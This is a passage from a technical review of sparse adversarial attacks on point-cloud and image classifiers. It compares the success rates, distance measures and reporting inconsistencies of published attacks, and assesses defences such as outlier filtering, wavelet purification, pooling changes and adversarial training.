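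The One Point Attack is at the other extreme, with a Hausdorff distance 45 times that of the joint optimisation. Some of this difference may come from scale, because Kim and colleagues fit each object into a unit cube, while Tan and Kotthaus use a range from −1 to 1 along each axis. If this makes Tan and Kotthaus's objects twice as large, the ratio falls to about 22. Tan and Kotthaus also calculate the Chamfer distance by adding the averages in the two directions, while Kim and colleagues take the larger. For short moves the two averages are nearly equal, so adding them would roughly double the joint optimisation's 0.00016.

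Tan and Kotthaus consider the distance their point moves acceptable. Spread evenly over the three axes, it is 0.488 per axis, or 24.4% of the range, which they compare to changing a grey pixel by 62 levels out of 255. Unlike the pixel, though, the moved point ends up alone in empty space. Judging from the published distances, its old position was about 0.04 from the nearest remaining point, so it now lies roughly 20 times as far from the cloud as neighbouring points lie from each other. Filters that remove outlying points can find it easily.

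### One attack with different numbers of points

Papers differ in scale, formula and search, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the number of points. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by running SCP, their attack that selects points by second derivatives, with different limits on the number of points. The last column below is an estimate that multiplies the earth mover's distance by 1,024 and divides by the number of moved points. Where that number is given as "about 30", the estimate uses 34, the figure from their main experiment.

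| Points moved | Success | Hausdorff distance | ℓ2 size | Earth mover's distance | Average move per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.0606 | 0.449 | 0.00062 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.0268 | 0.440 | 0.00090 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.0192 | 0.443 | 0.00125 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.0091 | 0.476 | 0.00178 | 0.09 |
| About 30 | 100% | 0.0032 | 0.521 | 0.00199 | 0.06 |

Changing five points is enough for most of the success. Changing more mainly shortens each move, from an average of 0.32 with two points to 0.06 with about 30. But the total movement rises from 0.63 to 2.04, so this trade-off is less favourable than in the opening example, where the total stayed the same. The measured disturbance to the surface's local curvature also rises, to almost four times its value with two points.

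The Hausdorff distance falls by a factor of 19, while the average move falls by a factor of about five. Tang and colleagues don't give the formula for the distance, but the published values are probably squared. With about 30 points, the average move is 0.06 and the Hausdorff distance is only 0.0032. If that distance weren't squared, nearly every moved point would have to land almost exactly on another original point, which is implausible in a cloud with gaps of about 0.04. The square root of 0.0032 is 0.056, which is close to the average move. If we take the square root of all the published values, the distance falls from 0.25 to 0.056, a factor of 4.4.

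If so, Tang and colleagues' comparison with the joint optimisation is misleading. They list SCP's 0.0032 next to Kim and colleagues' 0.0188, which follows an unsquared formula, so SCP appears to move its points about a sixth as far. Taking the square root of SCP's figure suggests that it moves them three times as far, or one and a half times if Kim and colleagues' objects are half as large. Part of SCP's higher success rate on PointNet may therefore come from longer moves rather than a better choice of points.

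The comparison with dense attacks is fairer if Tang and colleagues used the same formulas for all of them. SCP had a smaller Hausdorff distance than all five dense attacks on PointNet, but not on every network. On Mamba3D, the dense attack AOF moved all 1,024 points, while SCP moved 49. AOF still kept its farthest point slightly closer to the original cloud, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0071 compared with 0.0079 for SCP. But SCP moved the points far less in total, with an earth mover's distance only a seventh of AOF's.

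### Visible sticks

An attack can change relatively few points and still be easy to see. The stick attack places about a fifth of the cloud's points along thin rods that protrude from the object. The average distance per moved point is about 0.024, but the farthest point is 0.149 from the original cloud, which is consistent with rods that start at the surface. On ScanObjectNN, the farthest distance is 0.167.

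None of the distances so far accounts for how the moved points are arranged. If the attack scattered the same 210 points around the bed, each as far from the surface as before, the count would stay the same and the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances could too. A viewer would probably see the scattered points as noise but the rod as an extra part of the bed. An attacker could also build the rod, but not points floating in empty space. Sticks therefore do badly on the usual measures even though they might be more practical than attacks with smaller distances.

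### Limits based on local contrast

For images, Croce and Hein limit each pixel's change according to its surroundings. A slightly darker pixel stands out in a clear sky but not in grass, so a single limit for the whole image is either too loose for the sky or too strict for the grass. Their limit for pixel $i$ and colour channel $j$ depends on

$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}_{ij}, \sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\}},$$

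where $\sigma^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and $\sigma^{(y)}_{ij}$ is that of the pixel and the ones above and below it. The attack may then change the value $x_{ij}$ to

$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \le \lambda_i \le \kappa,$$

as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a channel has values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from left to right and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 from top to bottom. The standard deviations are 0.082 and 0.163, and the square root of the smaller is 0.286. With $\kappa = 0.4$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the middle value can change by at most 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.057. If the values from top to bottom were all 0.5, the middle value could not change at all. The rule protects uniform areas and straight horizontal and vertical edges, where an altered pixel is easy to spot. Since $\lambda_i$ is the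 same for all three channels, the attack mainly changes a pixel's brightness rather than its hue.

Croce and Hein illustrate the trade-off with two versions of one image. An attack without these limits changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes are clearly visible. An attack with the limits changed 2.7%, about 70 times as many, but Croce and Hein describe the result as imperceivable.

The limits also make the attack weaker. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 2.2% when the attack changed ten pixels freely, but 27.6% when it changed up to 100 pixels within the limits, even with the stronger of two search methods. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 3.6% with 15 freely changed pixels and 49.2% with 50 restricted ones.

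### How concentrated a change has to be

An attacker can limit the total size of the changes, measured by the ℓ1 norm, instead of the number of changed values. Attacks under this limit tend to concentrate the change on a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks need this concentration to succeed. They kept the ℓ1 limit, added a cap on the change to any single colour value, and tightened the cap in steps.

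They measure concentration by effective support,

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes. Applied to the displacements in the opening example, this gives exactly 1, 36 and 1,024. Unlike the ℓ0 count, however, it hardly rises when an attack adds many tiny changes to a few large ones.

Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks on six combinations of image dataset and undefended network. In all 18 cases, the change to each value could be capped at 32/255 or less while keeping at least 95% of the original attack's success rate. At the tightest cap that met this threshold, the largest change typically fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, capping these changes at 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, while the largest change fell by 97%. In some cases the changes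 were still fairly sparse. On one CIFAR-10 network, the effective support rose from 37 to 90 out of 3,072 values for the same total change.

The cap has to apply during the attack's search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped the finished changes at 16/255, one attack's success rate was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the cap applied throughout. For FMN, which looks for the smallest successful change, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping only removes part of the change, while a search under the cap can spread the change over other values.

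The percentages of success kept slightly understate how much the caps reduce success, because the search without a cap sometimes performed poorly. On an ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change that the cap allows is also available without it, so a perfect search would do at least as well without the cap.

Large individual changes seem to matter more against some defended networks. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This training makes a network better at withstanding small changes to every value, so an attacker gains less from spreading the change out. A different attack kept its success on the same networks under caps, one as tight as 4/255, but it had rarely succeeded on the ImageNet network even without a cap.

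Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, vary the norm itself. The ℓp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and a larger $p$ penalises large individual changes more heavily. For the three attacks in the opening example, the norm is 0.72 each time when $p = 1$. When $p = 1.5$, it is 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07. With $p = 2$, the norm is the ℓ2 size in the first table, and the gap between the attacks is wider still.

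Duhme and colleagues tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine types of network and four collections of images. To compare attacks of equal strength, they set the limit for each norm so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They then measured the sparsity of the changes and their smoothness, meaning how little blurring alters them. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparsity and smoothness, though the best value depended on the network and the images. The usual choices of 1 and 2 were mostly not the best.

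The Hoyer measure, one of the sparsity measures Duhme and colleagues use, also compares the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and would give the three attacks scores of 1, 0.84 and 0. A change that is sparse by this measure may still alter every pixel slightly. Duhme and colleagues accept this because they consider very small changes imperceptible. Their results are therefore more useful to an attacker who wants to limit noticeable changes than to one who can physically alter only a few pixels.

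### Whether people notice

All these measures are partly stand-ins for what a person would notice, and there is little evidence that they succeed. Shirian and colleagues also used LPIPS and DISTS, two image distances based on the features of trained neural networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 with a cap of 4/255, LPIPS fell by 68% and DISTS by 62%, but they say they do not claim that people would find the changes harder to see. Duhme and colleagues say the link between pixel norms and human perception is not straightforward, since a slightly shifted or rotated image can look natural even when the pixel distance is large.

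For point clouds, Kim and colleagues, Tan and Kotthaus, and Tang and colleagues all rely on distances and illustrations and report no tests with viewers. Kim and colleagues claim that their altered scans look like ordinary noise, but this is hard to check from their pictures, which show the moved points in red. A fair test would ask people to pick out the altered clouds from a mix of altered and unaltered ones, with no points coloured. Repeating the test with the same total movement spread over 1, 36 and 1,024 points would show whether the number of moved points, the largest displacement or something else best predicts what people notice.

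How noticeable a change is may depend on the object as much as on the attack. A point 0.02 above a smooth tabletop could be as conspicuous as a dark pixel in a photo of a clear sky, while the same displacement in a rough scan of a sofa might look like scanner error. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance would give the same value in both cases.

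## What the reported success rates depend on

Each success rate given so far applies only to one trained network, one attack goal, one amount of computation and one way of measuring the result. Changing any of these can change the rate as much as switching to a different attack.

### The network under attack

Kim and colleagues developed their joint optimisation on PointNet and then ran it on four other networks: PointNet++, DGCNN, SpiderCNN (which applies learned filters to each point's neighbours) and PointASNL (which adjusts its sampling of the cloud to handle outliers and noise).

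| Network | ModelNet40: success | ModelNet40: points moved | ScanObjectNN: success | ScanObjectNN: points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 | 91.7% | 34 |
| PointNet++ | 88.8% | 59 | 94.1% | 50 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.9% | 57 | 86.3% | 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.2% | 45 | 55.9% | 47 |
| DGCNN | 62.2% | 107 | 66.5% | 103 |

The well-known result, in which the attack succeeded nine times in ten by moving about 4% of the points, is specific to PointNet. On DGCNN, the attack moved three times as many points and still failed on more than a third of the clouds. The published Chamfer distance on ModelNet40 was also five times as large for DGCNN as for PointNet, so shorter moves didn't make up for the larger number of points.

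Kim and colleagues call DGCNN the most robust of the five networks, but the attack failed more often against PointASNL on the scans. The low average point count for PointASNL is hard to interpret because it may cover only successful attacks, which would leave out the clouds that would have needed the most points.

### Why neighbourhoods help

PointNet computes each point's features from that point alone. DGCNN computes them from the links between a point and its neighbours. In simplified form, with $N(i)$ for the neighbours of point $i$, a feature is

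$$f_i = \max_{j \in N(i)} h(p_i,\; p_j - p_i).$$

If each point's only neighbour is the point itself, the difference $p_j - p_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to PointNet's. Tan and Kotthaus also observe this and argue that larger neighbourhoods make a feature depend on several points.

Suppose each point has 20 neighbours and the attacker moves one point slightly. This changes one of the 20 links for each nearby point, whose feature changes only if that link supplied the maximum or now exceeds it. Other links often have nearly the same value, so the attacker may have to move several neighbours to change the feature much. PointNet++ also groups points at several scales and combines the results, so each decision depends on still more points.

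However, a moved point belongs to many neighbourhoods and can disturb all of them at once, which can make an attack easier. The design alone therefore doesn't show which network is harder to attack.

Which network is easier to fool also depends on the attack. When Tang and colleagues tested Kim and colleagues' attack on newer networks, it succeeded less often on Point Transformer than on DGCNN and had to move more points. Their own attack, SCP, needed fewer points on Point Transformer than on DGCNN. The One Point Attack fooled PointNet++ slightly more often than PointNet, but it had to move the point much further.

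### Any wrong class or a chosen one

The success rates of about 90% for Kim and colleagues' attack and 100% for SCP come from untargeted attacks. Tan and Kotthaus also tried targeted versions of their two attacks on PointNet. These lower the true class's score while raising the target's. They used three kinds of target: the class with the second-highest score on the original cloud, a random wrong class, and the class with the lowest score.

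| Target | One Point Attack: success | One Point Attack: distance | Critical Traversal Attack: success | Critical Traversal Attack: points | Critical Traversal Attack: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up class | 58.5% | 0.93 | 99.5% | 5 | 0.81 |
| Random class | 20.9% | 10.8 | 97.7% | 10 | 2.31 |
| Least likely class | 6.3% | 4.80 | 99.0% | 13 | 3.06 |

The untargeted One Point Attack succeeded on 98.7% of objects, so requiring a specific target class made a large difference even when that class was the runner-up. If both tests used the same objects, the untargeted attack succeeded and the attack targeting the runner-up failed on at least 40% of them. For these objects, either the untargeted attack must have changed the prediction to some other class, or the targeted search missed a solution.

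An untargeted attack only needs one of 39 wrong classes to overtake the true class. For a target class $t$, the condition is

$$F_t(P') > \max_{c \neq t} F_c(P'),$$

so the target has to beat all 39 other classes. With a single point, the attacker has only three coordinates to adjust. Ten points provide thirty, which helps to explain why the Critical Traversal Attack loses so little.

The wrong classes that the untargeted attacks produced support this explanation. The One Point Attack caused most objects of a class to be mistaken for the same wrong class, such as doors for curtains. The Critical Traversal Attack's errors were spread more evenly across classes. A single distant point seems able to make PointNet predict only a few of its possible classes.

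The targeted attacks move points a long way. Each axis runs from −1 to 1, so an average distance of 10.8 puts a point far outside the object's surroundings. Even the Critical Traversal Attack moved its farthest point by at least 2.31 on average for a random target. The dense attack of Xiang and colleagues also reached every target class it tried, but its changes were almost impossible to see. The trade-off for moving few points is therefore much worse in a targeted attack.

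### From one network to another

Altered clouds rarely fool a network other than the one they were built for. Tan and Kotthaus tested this with both their attacks on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. Clouds made for PointNet had little effect on the other two networks, and clouds made for DGCNN had little effect on PointNet++. However, clouds made for PointNet++ did affect DGCNN. Tan and Kotthaus attribute the stability of PointNet++ to its grouping of points at several scales.

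Even a low transfer rate can overstate how well an attack transfers. PointNet++ is 90.7% accurate on ModelNet40, so it misclassifies about 9% of the clouds without any attack. Only 7.7% of the adversarial clouds that Kim and colleagues made for PointNet also fooled PointNet++. Most of those could be ordinary mistakes, unless the count excludes clouds that PointNet++ would have misclassified anyway.

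For images, recent work has tried to make sparse attacks transfer better. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks that train a second network, the generator, to alter images. The generator learns from many images how to fool one source network, and the attacker then uses its output on other networks. Its training minimises

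$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{spa}},$$

where the first term falls as the source network makes more mistakes and the second as the generator changes fewer pixels. Earlier attacks fix $\lambda$ for a whole stage of training, although nobody knows in advance what share of pixels a given $\lambda$ will produce.

Song and Jung adjust $\lambda$ after every pass through the training images. If $\rho_t$ is the average share of changed pixels in pass $t$ and $\rho^*$ is the share they want, the relative error is

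$$e_t = \frac{\rho_t - \rho^*}{\rho^*}.$$

They change $\lambda$ by a constant $\kappa$ times this error, plus a fraction $1 - c$ of the previous adjustment, but never let $\lambda$ fall below zero. Suppose the target is 10%, $\kappa$ is 0.001, $c$ is 0.5 and there is no earlier adjustment. If the generator changes 15% of the pixels, the error is 0.5 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.0005. If it then changes only 8%, the error is −0.2, but adding half of the previous adjustment still raises $\lambda$ by 0.00005. This momentum explains why, in one of their runs, the share of changed pixels fell to between 4% and 5% before returning to the target.

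The table shows average success rates for attacks built on ResNet-50. The target share was 10% of the pixels, or about 5,000 in an ImageNet photograph of the usual size. Song and Jung limited the change to each colour value to 10/255. TSAA and GPG are two of the generator-based attacks. The last column counts an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the pixels in that image.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Five other convolutional networks | Five transformers | All ten, with a limit per image |
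|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD<sub>0</sub> | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| TSAA | 75.4% | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| TSAA with feedback | 84.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| GPG | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| GPG with feedback | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |

The attacks that succeeded almost every time on ResNet-50 transferred worst to other convolutional networks. An attack's success on the source network is therefore a poor guide to its success on other networks, even when comparing attacks that change a similar number of pixels.

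Feedback raised the average success rates, but unevenly. TSAA's success rate rose from 32.3% to 75.3% on a wider version of ResNet-50 but fell from 13.5% to 11.9% on Inception-v3, a convolutional network with a different design. A third attack, which can alter only the regions that matter most to the source network, gained almost nothing. Song and Jung tested only one source network and one target share, so the gains might differ with others.

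The last column reverses part of the ranking. Without feedback, TSAA and GPG beat PGD<sub>0</sub> and sparse-PGD when only the average share of changed pixels mattered, but lost to them under a limit for each image. More than 60% of the images that TSAA and GPG altered exceeded the limit. An attack that changes more pixels in difficult images and fewer in easy ones looks better under an average than under a limit. The 36 points of Kim and colleagues' attack are also an average, so a limit for each point cloud could similarly change how attacks on point clouds rank.

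### Computation and settings

Kim and colleagues' attack takes 250 steps. SCP runs ten rounds of 500 steps, or 5,000 in total, twenty times as many, and it also has to choose its points first. More steps give a search more chances to succeed and more time to reduce how far it moves the points.

The purpose of the rounds may matter more than their number. After each round, SCP changes the weight of the distance penalty for that cloud, which allows longer moves if the cloud is difficult to attack. Kim and colleagues searched for one good pair of weights and used it throughout. With their weight of 50, a Hausdorff distance of 0.02 adds 1 to the objective, which is the most the margin loss can contribute when the scores are probabilities. If a successful attack needs a longer move than that, the objective is lower when the cloud is left unaltered. Some of their failures may therefore be due to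 the penalty rather than the network's resistance.

This could also exaggerate the difference between networks. On DGCNN, the average Hausdorff distance was 0.0354, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.77. If Kim and colleagues kept the weights they had chosen for PointNet, DGCNN's low success rate could partly result from unsuitable weights. The One Point Attack's results could have the same problem, because Tan and Kotthaus chose its step size by a search on PointNet.

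Tang and colleagues don't correct for these differences when they compare SCP with older sparse attacks. They set up SCP to reach its highest possible success rate but kept the older attacks at the settings from their original papers. SCP's lead on PointNet (100% against 89.4%) therefore reflects its extra steps and more flexible penalty as well as any improvement in how it chooses points.

The two rates also seem to come from different copies of PointNet. For Kim and colleagues' attack, Tang and colleagues list exactly the success rates, distances and point counts that Kim and colleagues published for PointNet on both test sets. For DGCNN, the figures differ:

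| Kim and colleagues' attack on DGCNN | Success | Points moved | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, original paper | 62.2% | 107 | 0.0354 |
| ModelNet40, Tang and colleagues | 73.6% | 138 | 0.0191 |
| ScanObjectNN, original paper | 66.5% | 103 | 0.0294 |
| ScanObjectNN, Tang and colleagues | 78.3% | 110 | 0.0115 |

Tang and colleagues most likely copied the results for PointNet and ran the attack themselves on DGCNN. The success rate changed by more than eleven percentage points on both test sets, although the attack and the type of network were the same. A difference of five or ten percentage points between attacks in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better.

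### Distances that may use different formulas

Tan and Kotthaus compare their attacks with results copied from Kim and colleagues' paper, including the Chamfer distances. The published figures confirm that Tan and Kotthaus add the two directions instead of taking the larger, as Kim and colleagues do. When one of 1,024 points moves far away, the sum of the two directions should be

$$\frac{0.845 + 0.040}{1024} \approx 0.000864,$$

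where 0.845 is the distance from the moved point to the original cloud and 0.040 is the gap between its old position and the nearest remaining point. This is the Chamfer distance in their main table. Taking the larger direction would have given 0.000825.

If the same formula were used to calculate Chamfer distance for both attacks, the One Point Attack's distance would be about three times that of Kim and colleagues' attack, rather than more than five times.

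The same calculation shows that another of Tan and Kotthaus's tables contains a misprint. The table swaps digits, giving a Chamfer distance of 0.000845 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.864. These values would leave a gap of only 0.001 at the point's old position, which is far too small for a cloud of 1,024 points.

Tang and colleagues probably squared SCP's Hausdorff distances, as the previous section explained, but squaring alone doesn't account for their figures. On PointNet, SCP moved 34 points with an ℓ2 size of 0.521, so the typical move, measured as a root mean square, was

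$$\frac{0.521}{\sqrt{34}} \approx 0.089.$$

The square root of the published Hausdorff distance is only 0.056, and a typical move cannot be longer than the longest one. Some points must therefore have landed closer to another point's original position than to their own, as happens when a point slides along a surface. This check is rough because the figures are averages over many objects, but they fit well if the published distance is squared and points slid along the surface. Tang and colleagues print no formula that would confirm this.

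Kim and colleagues do print a formula without squares, but their results suggest they may have squared the distances too. The saliency-based attacks and the attack on random points seem to share a limit of 0.0025, which is the square of 0.05, and 0.05 would be a natural setting. An unsquared limit of 0.0025 would be a small fraction of the gap between neighbouring points, yet moving 413 random points by at most that much supposedly changed PointNet's classification of more than half the clouds.

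Squaring would also explain why Kim and colleagues' results for added points are hard to reconcile with Arya and colleagues'. If Kim and colleagues' published distance of 0.0198 is squared, the real distance is about 0.14. Arya and colleagues' attack, with a limit of 0.1, succeeded almost as often by adding 25 points, on 88.5% of ModelNet40 clouds.

This evidence is circumstantial, because 0.0025 is itself a round number. But which attack moves its points further depends on whether Kim and colleagues also squared their distances. If only Tang and colleagues did, SCP's farthest point moved about three times as far as that of Kim and colleagues' attack. If both did, SCP's farthest point moved less than half as far (0.056 compared with 0.137), and Tang and colleagues' claim of smaller distortion holds. The One Point Attack's distance of 0.845 would then be about six times that of Kim and colleagues'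 attack instead of 45 times. All these ratios ignore differences in how the papers scale their clouds.

### Two points or six

Tan and Kotthaus's tables give both 2 and 6 as the number of points the Critical Traversal Attack moved on PointNet. The correct figure is probably 6, because the paper's supplementary material reports that a small penalty on distance reduced the average to 3.04, which would not be a reduction from 2.

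The main comparison table is evidence against this. It has a separate row for the attack with a distance penalty, where the attack moved 6 points on average and succeeded on 99.6% of objects. The 6 in the table that compares networks could have come from that row by mistake. The published figures don't settle the question, but the code is public, so anyone could rerun the attack and count the points it moves.

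### What a fair comparison needs

For images, sparse-AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every network, but none of these papers on point clouds uses a comparable standard test. A fair comparison would use the same trained networks and the same clouds, scaled in the same way, and would leave out clouds that a network misclassifies before the attack. Tan and Kotthaus leave out such clouds, but they also draw the same number of objects from each class, which gives rare classes more weight than they have in the full test set.

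Each attack should also get the same amount of computation, measured by how often it runs the network and computes gradients. Researchers would need to tune every attack separately for every network, on clouds left out of the final test. Since several attacks start from random choices, each should run more than once. Kim and colleagues' attack moved 34 points on average in one experiment on ScanObjectNN and 37 in another with the same kind of start.

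A single program should then measure all the altered clouds. Publishing the clouds would make this easy. The whole ModelNet40 test set, at 1,024 points per cloud, is about 7.6 million numbers, or 30 megabytes. With the original and altered clouds in the same order, anyone could count the moved points, measure every displacement and apply any version of the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance.

Success should be reported for fixed limits on both the number of points and the length of each move. If $n$ is the number of clouds in the test, the rate for a budget $k$ and a maximum displacement $\epsilon$ is

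$$S(k, \epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{P : \text{the attack finds } P' \text{ with } m(P') < 0,\ \|P' - P\|_0 \le k,\ \max_i \|p'_i - p_i\|_2 \le \epsilon\}.$$

For each $\epsilon$, this gives a full curve of success rate against the number of points. The published results cover only parts of it. The One Point Attack gives the rate for $k = 1$ with no limit on displacement, and SCP's runs with 2 to about 30 points don't limit displacement either. Arya and colleagues limit both the number of points and the distance, but they add points instead of moving them and measure each added point's distance to the nearest original point.

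Kim and colleagues plot success against the number of points changed, and their attack succeeds much more often than the others when few points may move. But the saliency-based attacks there probably had a tighter limit $\epsilon$ on how far points could move. Rerunning all the attacks with several values of $\epsilon$ would show how much of the difference comes from choosing better points and how much from moving them further.

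## Defences against changes to a few points

The One Point Attack leaves a single point isolated from the rest of the cloud, so an obvious defence is to delete isolated points before classification. This works less well against an attack that moves thirty points slightly. Other defences change the network, its training or how it computes its prediction.

### Removing outlying points

The standard filter for point clouds is statistical outlier removal. Naderi and Bajić describe a version that uses each point's two nearest neighbours:

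1. For each point, compute the average distance $d_i$ to its two nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances over the whole cloud.
3. Delete every point with $d_i > \mu + 1.1\,\sigma$.

Suppose a cloud of 1,024 points has $\mu = 0.04$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, which puts the threshold at 0.051. If an attacker moves one point to a distance of 0.85 from the others, $\sigma$ rises to 0.027 and the threshold to 0.071. The moved point's distance is still about twelve times the threshold, so the filter deletes it.

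If a point's neighbours are 0.04 away and the attacker moves it straight out from the surface by 0.02, its new distance from them is $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.045$. This is below the threshold, so the filter keeps the point, and it would keep 36 such points too. Kim and colleagues' attack would probably also pass if its published Hausdorff distance of 0.0188 is an ordinary distance. If it is a squared distance, the farthest point is about 0.137 from the original cloud, and the filter would probably catch it.

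If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 14% of them exceed the threshold even in an unaltered cloud, so the filter also deletes around 140 harmless points. An attacker can evade the filter by moving three points to nearly the same place. Each then has two close neighbours, so the filter keeps all three, however far they are from the object.

Tan and Kotthaus tested a simple outlier filter on their own attacks. It flagged 98.6% of the clouds from the One Point Attack and 99.2% of those from the Critical Traversal Attack. It identified every point that the One Point Attack moved, though this result probably covers only the flagged clouds, since finding every moved point would otherwise have flagged every cloud. It identified only 45.6% of the points that the Critical Traversal Attack moved, perhaps because the most distant points raised the threshold enough that the filter missed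 those that moved less.

Tan and Kotthaus conclude that their attacks pose no serious threat to existing networks. But they don't report how often the filter flags unaltered clouds, or whether PointNet's answer becomes correct again after the filter deletes the points it found. Neither attack was designed to avoid the filter.

Two other defences start with the same filter and then repair the cloud. According to Naderi and Bajić, DUP-Net uses a second network to add new points after the filter deletes some. IF-Defense instead moves the remaining points towards an estimate of the object's surface and spreads them out evenly. IF-Defense could in principle undo small displacements that the filter misses.

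### Purifying the cloud

*PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines deletion with smoothing. It needs no training and does not change the classifier, but it does use the classifier's gradients. It treats the coordinates as signals on a network that links neighbouring points. A signal has a high frequency if it changes sharply from one point to the next.

Li and colleagues argue that attacks that are hard to see concentrate on high frequencies. When neighbouring points move in opposite directions, their movements largely cancel out and the earth mover's distance stays small, but moving a whole region together visibly bends the shape. They found that, among disturbances of equal total size, those with higher frequencies produced a smaller earth mover's distance.

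A filter that removes high frequencies everywhere would also blur real edges, and a change in one place affects many frequencies at once. The method therefore uses wavelets, which measure rapid variation around each point separately:

1. Link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and compute the wavelet coefficients of the coordinates.
2. Score each point by how strongly its fine-scale coefficients affect the classifier's loss and how unusual its distance to its neighbours is.
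3. For points ranked between the top 1% and the top 10%, set the most influential band of fine-scale coefficients to zero and rebuild the cloud.
4. Delete the top 1%.

In a cloud of 1,024 points, the method deletes ten points and smooths 92. A single distant point should rank near the top and be deleted. But if an attack moves 36 points, at least 26 remain, and the defence depends on smoothing them.

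The main tests used five attacks that shift points subtly but do not focus on moving few of them. The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0.0% | 75.5% | 83.8% |
| GeoA3 | 0.0% | 62.3% | 80.2% |
| GSDA | 0.0% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 66.5% |
| SI-ADV | 0.0% | 63.1% | 75.5% |

Plain outlier removal does surprisingly well, given that these attacks are meant to avoid producing outliers. Perhaps the attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so that deleting even harmless points can undo them. The new method does better than outlier removal against all five attacks, but lowers accuracy on unaltered clouds by about one percentage point. Other defences sometimes beat it. A simple cut-off of high frequencies reached 78.1% against GSDA, and on DGCNN a diffusion-based purifier did better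 against three of the five attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested an attack that adds points, which reduced PointNet's accuracy to 2.3%, and purification raised it to 91.1%. The attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the purifier could look for displacements that it fails to remove, so the accuracies in the table are upper bounds on accuracy against such an attacker.

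### Replacing max-pooling

Another approach is to change the part of PointNet that gives one point so much influence. With average pooling, moving point $i$ to $q$ changes feature $j$ by only

$$\frac{h_j(q) - h_j(p_i)}{N}.$$

In a cloud of 1,024 points, an attacker who moves one point must change that point's feature by about 102 to change the average by 0.1. The attacker can still do this by moving the point far enough, if the feature keeps growing with distance. Median pooling prevents this because moving one point can shift the median only to a neighbouring value in the sorted list, however far the point moves.

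Tan and Kotthaus trained PointNet with four kinds of pooling and ran the One Point Attack on each version. The last column below is an estimate of robust accuracy based on the other two columns. The estimate is rough because they attacked the same number of objects from each class.

| Pooling | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 1% |
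| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 46% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 64% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 74% |

Median pooling almost eliminates the attack but makes PointNet misclassify a quarter of unaltered clouds, about twice as many as before. Average pooling lowers accuracy on these clouds by only 3.3 percentage points and stops more than half of the attacks.

With a fixed number of points, networks with average or sum pooling can represent the same functions. The sum is 1,024 times the average, and the next layer can cancel this factor with smaller weights. The differences in accuracy and attack success must therefore come from how the networks trained or how well the attack's settings suited them.

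Tan and Kotthaus kept the settings they had chosen for max-pooling and did not redesign the attack for the other versions. This matters most for median pooling, because only points in the middle of the sorted list have a gradient. The selected point may have almost no gradient, so the attack could miss a successful position even if one exists. A search that doesn't use gradients could test this.

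The experiment also covers only one moved point. Moving 36 points can shift a median by up to 36 places in the sorted list, which might be enough to change the answer. Median pooling resists the attack best, and its insensitivity to extreme values explains this better than Tan and Kotthaus's suggestion that spreading the attributions over more points makes a network more robust. In their own results, median pooling's attributions are slightly less even than those of average and sum pooling (a Gini coefficient of 0.57, compared with 0.53 and 0.49).

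Naderi and Bajić report that Sun and colleagues found that max-pooling makes training on attacked examples less effective. Sun and colleagues' alternative, DeepSym, sorts the values of each feature and learns how to combine them.

### Training against sparse attacks

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. For a budget of $k$ pixels, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average over the training images of

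$$\max_{\|\delta\|_0 \le k} L_\theta(x + \delta, y),$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its true class and $\delta$ the attacker's change. Since nobody can compute this maximum exactly, training uses the best change that a particular attack finds.

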